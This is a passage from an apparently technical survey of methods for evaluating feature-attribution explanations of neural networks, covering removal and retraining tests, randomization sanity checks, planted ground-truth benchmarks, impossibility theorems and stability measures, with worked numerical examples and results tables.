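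Seth and colleagues describe a high sufficiency value as good, but their formula subtracts the output on the kept features from the original output, so a high value means that those features fail to reproduce the original output. Their sufficiency and comprehensiveness formulas also include a factor of k/n, which makes the results grow with the number of selected features. Results from their package are not comparable with those from papers that use the standard definitions.

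Some newer tests for language models perturb each token to a degree that depends on its score, instead of deleting a fixed number of tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can be unfair, because the test removes different amounts of information for methods whose scores are spread differently. It corrects for the expected loss of information. It also plots results at several levels of retained information, which helps distinguish methods that find a small sufficient set of tokens from those that find all the relevant ones.

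### The objection to removal

All these tests query the model on damaged inputs, and a model may perform badly on them whether or not the missing features mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their image classifier, a ResNet-50, was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise them, but the original network could not use it.

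Removal tests can compare attribution methods unfairly, even when the same number of pixels is removed for each, because removing scattered pixels leaves a very different picture from removing a solid block. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that the ordinary test sometimes rates completely random scores above scores that match the correct explanation.

### Retraining the model

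Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces each image's highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The faster the new network's accuracy falls as the share of replaced pixels grows, the better the attribution.

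ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of 18 methods, three datasets and five removal levels, for a total of 1,350 training runs. They found that plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient.

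These results are hard to interpret because the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed pixels.

Hooker and colleagues show how the original and retrained networks can differ, using a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the other twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to disappear. They count this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features contain the same random noise, so a linear model can predict better by using the twelve to subtract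 that noise from the four. The original model could therefore have depended on the twelve, even though the retrained model didn't need them.

RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) measures how much the removed pixels matter for predicting the label, which can differ from how much they matter to a particular model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a two-pixel image. The label always equals the first pixel, and an attribution highlights whichever pixel the model is supposed to use. Suppose every attribution is replaced with one that always highlights the first pixel. The new attribution contains no information about the model, but its ROAR result improves because the pixel that carries the label is always removed.

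### Filling the gaps more carefully

Retraining also creates a problem that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls class information leakage. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test replaces it with a blank patch. A retrained network can infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution scores poorly.

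Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on only the shapes of the removed regions. When one attribution method chose the regions, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed region harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

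| Rank correlation over eight methods | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods. Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad came last among four methods in one order and first in the other. When the pixels were filled with averages of their neighbours, the rankings mostly agreed. Retraining the model then changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues dropped that step, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

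A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement, though Rong and colleagues point out that the two orders may measure different abilities, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding relevant ones. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. It does not carry over to text because neighbouring words cannot be averaged in a comparable way.

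Agreement between the two orders also does not show that either is right. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. The likely reason is the shape of the removed region. In a test on bird photographs that chose which pixels to remove without using the model, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

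Among unblurred maps, a measure of roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This weakens the conclusions that researchers can draw from a ROAR or ROAD ranking, including the original one. A smooth map may still do well because it is accurate, since objects are connected regions and an accurate map of them may be smooth. Song and colleagues recommend publishing each map's roughness beside its result.

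### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

F-Fidelity, a test by Zheng and colleagues, keeps some training but makes it independent of the attributions. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, up to a fraction β of all features. It then removes random subsets of the top s features, ranked by attribution score, and never more than the fraction β of all features at a time. If an input has 1,000 features and β is 0.1, the test removes at most 100 at a time, so no test input has more features missing than the fine-tuning inputs could have.

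The main measure is an average over many inputs:

FFid⁺ = average of [ correct(x) − P(correct after partial removal of the top s) ]

Here correct(x) is 1 if the fine-tuned copy gives the right label and 0 if not. A second measure, FFid⁻, instead removes part of the lower-scoring features, and a smaller drop is better.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took existing attributions and replaced them step by step with noise, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it removed the most relevant pixels first. The signs are reversed from the original, so 1 means the order was recovered perfectly and −1 means it was exactly reversed. Partial removal is the same procedure without fine-tuning.

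| Attribution and pictures | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the only test with no reversed ranking here, though it reaches only 0.60 on the second row. In the other two rows, partial removal does just as well without any fine-tuning, so removing less accounts for much of the benefit. Noise makes a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a test that gave smoother maps higher scores, regardless of their accuracy, could also pass this check.

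F-Fidelity requires training data and one round of fine-tuning, which can be reused for every attribution method. On two text datasets, it offered almost no advantage because the ordinary test already recovered the right order nearly every time. Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring the model's accuracy at several levels of random masking, since the ordinary test is enough if accuracy stays high.

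The test still evaluates a modified copy, whose behaviour may differ from the original's. Fine-tuning also changes what removal means, because a network trained to give the right answer despite missing features learns to infer them from the ones that remain. Zheng and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that it does this perfectly. If x2 is always half of x1, such a network performs just as well without x2. As with conditional replacement, the test then shows which features carry information that the others lack, instead of how the original model uses each one.

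### Models trained with masking

If the model in use has learned to handle missing inputs, it can be tested directly, which removes the gap between the tested copy and the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on text with masked tokens. This training did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model.

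*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to all of pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, trains on text that ranges from lightly to heavily masked. The paper separates two conditions for a faithful attribution. Validity requires the model to have trained on the kind of altered input that defines the scores. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of the alteration within a stated tolerance.

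Training with masks ensures only validity. Steerling-8B's own input scores are leave-one-out scores, so they can still miss redundant passages. Like the fine-tuned copies, the model may also fill in a masked word from its context. But here the model being tested is the one people use, so if masking a word has little effect, that result accurately describes the model's behaviour.

The drawback is that developers have to build the model this way. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That is a modest loss for a new model, but the approach does not help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

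### Criteria that disagree

Even with perfectly familiar inputs, the choice of criterion can determine which attribution is judged most faithful. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features, which outputs 20 when all are present, to prove that three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

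| Scores for the four features | Infidelity, lower is better | Sufficiency of the top two, lower is better | Comprehensiveness of the top two, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here uses single removals, which lower the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the scores in the top row match these drops exactly. But keeping only that row's top two features leaves an output of just 1. Features 3 and 4 seem unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing both lowers the output by 19. A different row scores best on each criterion, and none of these results is an error. The rankings differ because the features interact, not because the inputs are unfamiliar.

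Shanklin and colleagues specify each criterion in three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs the test uses and how often it uses them. The assessment determines what counts as a good response from the model. The aggregation combines the individual assessments into one number.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
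| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Summed scores paired with the drop in output | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Drop in output | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Output that remains | Mean of one value |
| Insertion area | Top features restored, in sets of growing size | Output | Weighted mean |

They argue that the criteria all treat faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that a list of scores can be read as different claims about that behaviour. A reader may take the top two features to be necessary for the output, sufficient for it, or simply the two with the largest individual effects. One of these claims can be true when another is false, so the choice of criterion has to depend on how the explanation will be used. The argument covers tests that query a fixed model, so it does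 not extend to ROAR.

This explains the disagreement well, but it also lets a developer choose a flattering criterion and justify it afterwards. Shanklin and colleagues examine how far a real setting can narrow the choice. In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors and divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among these factors. It then names the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure gives the same ranking as a form of faithfulness correlation.

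A notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the reference should represent the standard for approval. One of the official examples compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing score. With a reference near that boundary, applicants can also see where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

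The law does not settle how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

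Leave-one-out scores would catch this case but miss redundant factors, such as two faults that each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of joint responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

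## Testing against known answers and randomized models

Researchers can also test an attribution method without removing parts of the input. They can randomize the model, or build a dataset or model for which they know the correct attribution in advance.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the parameter randomization test, the source of the result on guided backpropagation in the first section. The test has four steps:

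1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the attribution again.
3. Measure how similar the two attributions are.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

A method fails if the similarity stays high throughout. A variant randomizes one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to show which layers the attribution depends on.

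In the 2018 experiments, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should when the model's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of their absolute values stayed much higher, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps.

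The example network shows how this can happen. Suppose randomization turns the output weights of 2 and −1 into −2 and 1. Integrated gradients then gives −6 and 3 instead of 6 and −3, so the signs reverse but the absolute values stay the same.

Multiplying by the input also preserves a picture's outline. In an image of a white digit on black, the background scores 0 in any network, so the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map, and found that the conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

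In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the labels instead of the weights. They trained networks on the shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy, which a network can reach only by memorizing the pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the label.

### Why noisy maps pass

Other researchers later used the similarity values to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that these rankings conflict with removal tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods under randomization, but clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the test replaced image patches with a blurred copy.

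Noise is one cause. A common similarity measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

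Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the image network VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP still gave low scores to grass and to the surface of a lake. Skip connections also preserve some of the network's original behavior. When the same researchers randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained correlated with their original values, so a faithful explanation should have changed only partly.

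The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed the test.

### Revised versions, and a test of the tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the attributions of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. Gradient methods did worse once the averaging removed their noise. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

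Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into a histogram and computes the histogram's entropy H, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

[ H(after) − H(before) ] / H(before)

This takes only two attributions per input. It ranks guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 result. However, a histogram does not record position. If randomization changed the example network's scores from (6, −3) to (−3, 6), the entropy would stay the same and the test would detect no change. Hedström and colleagues also included a list of random scores as a control, and in some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the epsilon rule, though by small margins.

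Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the three tests are. A reliable test should return nearly the same results and rankings after slight noise in the inputs or weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1. Averaged over their 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods, the original test scores 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. The original was never the best of the three, but the improvement is small and all three are far from 1.

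Every real method tested produced maps that changed at least somewhat when the model's weights were randomized. The test is therefore best used as a pass-or-fail check. A map that stays the same after randomization is a good reason to reject a method, but a larger change is poor evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

### Planting the answer

Another approach is to decide in advance which features matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this to test Grad-CAM and related methods on images. Each image has a shape from one of six classes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) drawn over a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The answer key is a map of the shape. Some shapes are very small, to challenge the coarse heatmaps that these methods often produce.

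The design assumes that a network trained on these images uses the shapes. This assumption is more reasonable here than for bird photographs, where a network may also use the background. But a shape is visible only by contrast with its surroundings, so a faithful map could include some pixels just outside it.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) plants its answers in tables of numbers. Each dataset has 5,000 examples with 20 features and three classes. In the simplest version, only the first five features matter. Each class has a score, which is a weighted sum of those five features plus a little noise, and the label is the class with the highest score. A network with four hidden layers learns to predict the label, and the paper compares each method's attributions with this key:

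key for feature j = |Wⱼ·(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)| / (sum of the same quantity over the five features)

where Wⱼ is the feature's weight in the score of the class being explained. Two harder versions use nonlinear rules. The networks classified about 92% of the test examples correctly in the linear version and 84% to 85% in the other two, and the paper scores attributions only on those examples.

The answer key describes the rule that generated the data, but the network may have learned a different rule. Suppose a feature's weights for the three classes are 1, 1.5 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives 0, 0.5 and 1 and changes no labels, because the labels depend only on the differences between the classes' logits. A network could learn either set of weights and predict equally well. According to the key, the feature contributes to the first class's logit, but in a network that learned the second set,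 it does not.

*XAI-Units* (2025) makes this objection in general terms. Many different models can fit the same data, so answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for a hand-built model. The paper therefore supplies handcrafted networks whose behaviour is known from their weights.

Even when a model is built by hand, the evaluator still has to choose an answer key. The example network is handcrafted and fully known, yet this report has derived several defensible attributions for it. For its nonlinear data, *AGOP-IxG* computes the key by multiplying the rule's gradient by the input, which would give 6 and −3 here. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance as the change in the output after an intervention on one component. If the intervention replaces values with zeros, the key would be 4 and −3. The Shapley values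 of 5 and −2 would be wrong under either key.

A planted answer is most convincing when every reasonable definition of attribution agrees on it. In the earlier network where x2 always cancels out, x2 should score 0 under any of these definitions. LRP's positive-only rule and DLBacktrace's default mode both give x2 credit, so they fail the test.

### Suppressor variables

Definitions differ most on suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the label on its own but helps a model remove noise from other features, as the twelve noise features did in Hooker and colleagues' retraining example. Suppose the label is a signal s, one sensor records the signal plus interference, x1 = s + n, and another records only the interference, x2 = n. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly, although x2 alone carries no information about s.

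If s = 5 and n = 2, the inputs are 7 and 2, and gradient times input gives scores of 7 and −2. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) would count the −2 as an error, because it defines importance as statistical dependence between a feature and the label. Many popular methods did poorly by this standard on linear data built with suppressors.

The score of −2 describes the model correctly, because setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 5 to 7. A score of 0 would hide that. The argument for the stricter definition is about how people use the score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change the prediction without affecting the real outcome. A doctor who mistook x2 for a symptom would be misled even though the attribution was accurate.

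A benchmark's answer key must either include or exclude background pixels that help a network identify an object. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides tetrominoes, the four-square pieces from Tetris, in white noise, correlated noise or ImageNet photographs, and its key includes only the tetromino's pixels. In white noise, the pixels are independent, so the background cannot help. In correlated noise, nearby background pixels carry information about the noise on top of the shape. A good network can use that information, and the key then counts a faithful score for those background pixels as a false positive.

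### Measures that favour different methods

Many comparisons use natural photographs instead of synthetic data and treat the object's outline as the correct answer. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses this kind of measure alongside others.

Its main subject is methods that replace the straight path of integrated gradients with a curved one from an image generator. The generator, run in reverse, converts the photograph into noise, and the path leads from that noise back to the photograph. This changes the reference input as well as the path. To separate the two effects, the paper straightened the path, then swapped the starting noise between photographs, and finally used fresh random noise with no generator. The table gives the area under the removal curve when the most relevant pixels are removed first, averaged over three image collections and two networks. Lower values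 are better.

| Path and reference | Flow generator | Diffusion generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generated path from the photograph's own noise | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Straight path from the same noise | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Straight path from another photograph's noise | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Straight path from fresh random noise | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The generator's curved path and matched noise did not help here. The curved path was consistently better on only one of the paper's nine measures, and only with the flow generator. Averaging over 16 random-noise references lowered the area to 0.090 but took 16 times as many steps.

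The paper also compares its 15 methods on each image collection separately. The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on 1,480 photographs of cats and dogs. The pointing game score is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the animal. Class similarity is the SSIM between the map for the correct breed and the map for another breed chosen at random. It tests whether a map is specific to its class without changing the network's weights.

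| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 16 random-noise references | 0.070 | 0.299 | 0.864 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients, flow-generated path | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.830 | 0.651 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.194 | 0.187 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
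| Size of the gradient | 0.197 | 0.396 | 0.728 | 0.535 |
| Signed gradient | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.698 | 0.442 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.235 | 0.193 | 0.780 | 0.990 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.282 | 0.258 | 0.918 | 0.840 |

A different method scores best on each measure. Guided Grad-CAM is the best of the 15 methods at pointing to the animal and the worst on deletion. Its maps also change little when it is used to explain a different breed. A simple animal detector would produce the same pattern of results, so a high pointing score is weak evidence about how the network distinguishes breeds. The signed gradient scores best on class similarity, but that measure uses SSIM, so noise in the gradient's maps may improve its score.

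Integrated gradients with 16 random-noise references ranks first, second, third and second on the four measures. The measures have different weaknesses, so placing in the top three on all of them is better evidence than winning on any one. However, part of the lead comes from the extra computation of using 16 references. With one random reference, the results are 0.098, 0.207, 0.848 and 0.575.

### What completeness cannot tell a user

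Even a method that does well on such tests may be unable to answer a user's question. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would have raised their score, or a radiologist whether a network responds to a watermark at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at such questions.

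The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- The question concerns a small range of values around the input, and the reference, or part of the reference distribution, lies outside that range.
- The model may be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.

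Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the user's lowest probability of recognising a rising model, across all rising models, and let q be the same for falling models. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1 for every rule that uses only the attribution, so no such rule can achieve a higher sum than a coin toss, which gives exactly 1.

Three functions of one feature show why. The input is x = 2 and the reference is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(2) − f(0).

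| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C = ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(1 − x) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

A and B have the same score, but raising x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. A and C are identical for every x above 1, but their scores have opposite signs because they differ at the reference. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

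Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. Their summary is closer to the result of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof about correlated features. If x2 is always half of x1, one network may use x1 and an equally accurate one may use x2. A faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the two features tied.

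The functions p and q describe the worst case, and training may never produce anything so awkward, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple functions and trained networks. For the functions a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the reference distribution is suitable, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

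The second condition suggests moving the reference into the range of interest as a partial remedy. With a reference of 1.9 instead of 0, functions A and C each score 0.1 and B scores −0.1, so each score has the same sign as the function's slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it. One query at x = 2.1 returns 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which settles the direction of a small increase. To find out whether a network responds to a feature at all, they sample n values at random within a distance δ and check whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a response of at least ε is

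1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a response where there is none. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect a response with a probability of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially when several features vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same question takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

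## Measuring stability and cost

Even a faithful attribution is of little use if it changes when nothing relevant has changed, or if it takes too long to compute. Stability covers three separate properties:

- Repeatability: a second run on the same model and input returns the same scores.
- Local stability: similar inputs get similar scores.
- Resistance to manipulation: nobody can alter the scores at will behind an unchanged prediction, or hide the model's behaviour from the method.

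A method can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the plain gradient is repeatable, but it jumps wherever the function has a kink.

Repeatability is the easiest to check. For methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, rerunning with new seeds is enough. Gradients and backward-tracing methods draw no samples, but their results can still differ slightly between runs because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time. The package by Sankarapu and colleagues therefore fixes the random seeds and switches PyTorch to deterministic algorithms.

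### Maximum sensitivity

The usual measure of local stability is maximum sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined as the largest change in the scores within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here a(x) is the list of scores at x, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. Lower values mean greater stability.

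In the example network at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with r = 0.1, the gradient is (3, −3) at every nearby point, so its maximum sensitivity is 0. Gradient times input has a maximum sensitivity of 0.3 because its scores change with the input. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the network's output has a bend, where the gradient switches between (3, −3) and (−1, −1), a change of length 4.47, however small r is. An alternative measure divides the change in scores by the change in input, but this ratio has no upper limit at such a bend. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite.

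Software cannot check every nearby input, so it tests a few random ones and records the largest change. *FRInGe* uses 10 samples, with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel. Ten random directions will rarely include the worst one in an image with 150,000 values, so the estimate is usually too low and provides little information about deliberate attacks.

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the maximum sensitivity by 10, although the attribution is no less stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this makes methods hard to compare. The table shows how much the scale of the scores matters when x1 rises from 2 to 2.1 in the example network.

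| Method | Change in raw scores | Change after scaling scores to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.019 |
| DLBacktrace default mode, starting from the output's value | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| DLBacktrace default mode, starting from 100 | 1.36 | 0.015 |

After scaling, DLBacktrace is slightly more stable than gradient times input. Before scaling, with the package's default starting value of 100, it looks more than four times less stable.

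*FRInGe* scales the scores to length 1 before comparing them and divides each change by the size of the perturbation, so its "max sensitivity" differs from the original. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, still uses the raw formula. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without the radius, the number of samples and the scaling. Scaling the scores to length 1 also hides a change that doubles every score.

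A low maximum sensitivity also doesn't prove that an attribution is good, because one that returns the same list for every input has a maximum sensitivity of 0 and explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore also measured infidelity, the squared error in the output changes that the scores predict. They found that moderate smoothing can improve both measures. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad's averaging lowered the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, it lowered the sensitivity of integrated gradients from 0.93 to 0.48 and left infidelity almost unchanged. However, one measure can't replace the other, since the method with the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, had the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

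### Manipulated inputs

In 2019, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. showed that someone could change a heatmap almost at will by altering an image imperceptibly, while the prediction stayed nearly the same (summarised by Sarpong and Commey). This happens because a ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border. A small step across a border can therefore change the attribution scores a lot and the output hardly at all, as in the example network near (1, 2).

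Most defences since then train the model to have a smoother output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several of them in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They scaled each attribution to length 1 and searched for the small change to the input that moved it furthest, subtracting a penalty from the distance if the predicted log-probabilities also changed. Before the penalty, the distance is 2·sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the old and new attributions, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

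| Defence | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | Ordinary |
| Smooth activation function from the start | 75% | 0.10 | Ordinary |
| Smooth activation function swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | Ordinary |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | About four times ordinary |
| Training on adversarially altered images | 78% | 0.21 | An extra forward and backward pass per step |
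| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | Ordinary |

The third row is a real example of the constant attribution. Swapping the activation function reduced accuracy to chance, and the network's attributions became perfectly stable.

Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the last row. Large training steps keep the network out of sharply curved solutions, and they prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. The evidence comes from small datasets and networks trained from scratch, and the results varied widely between images. On a vision transformer, the same defence lowered sensitivity only from 0.11 to 0.07, and attributions read from softmax attention weights often did not improve. All these defences require control over training except swapping the activation function, which can be done on a finished model, but the ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy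 that way. For a model that can't be retrained, smoothing the attribution is safer.

### Models that recognise the test

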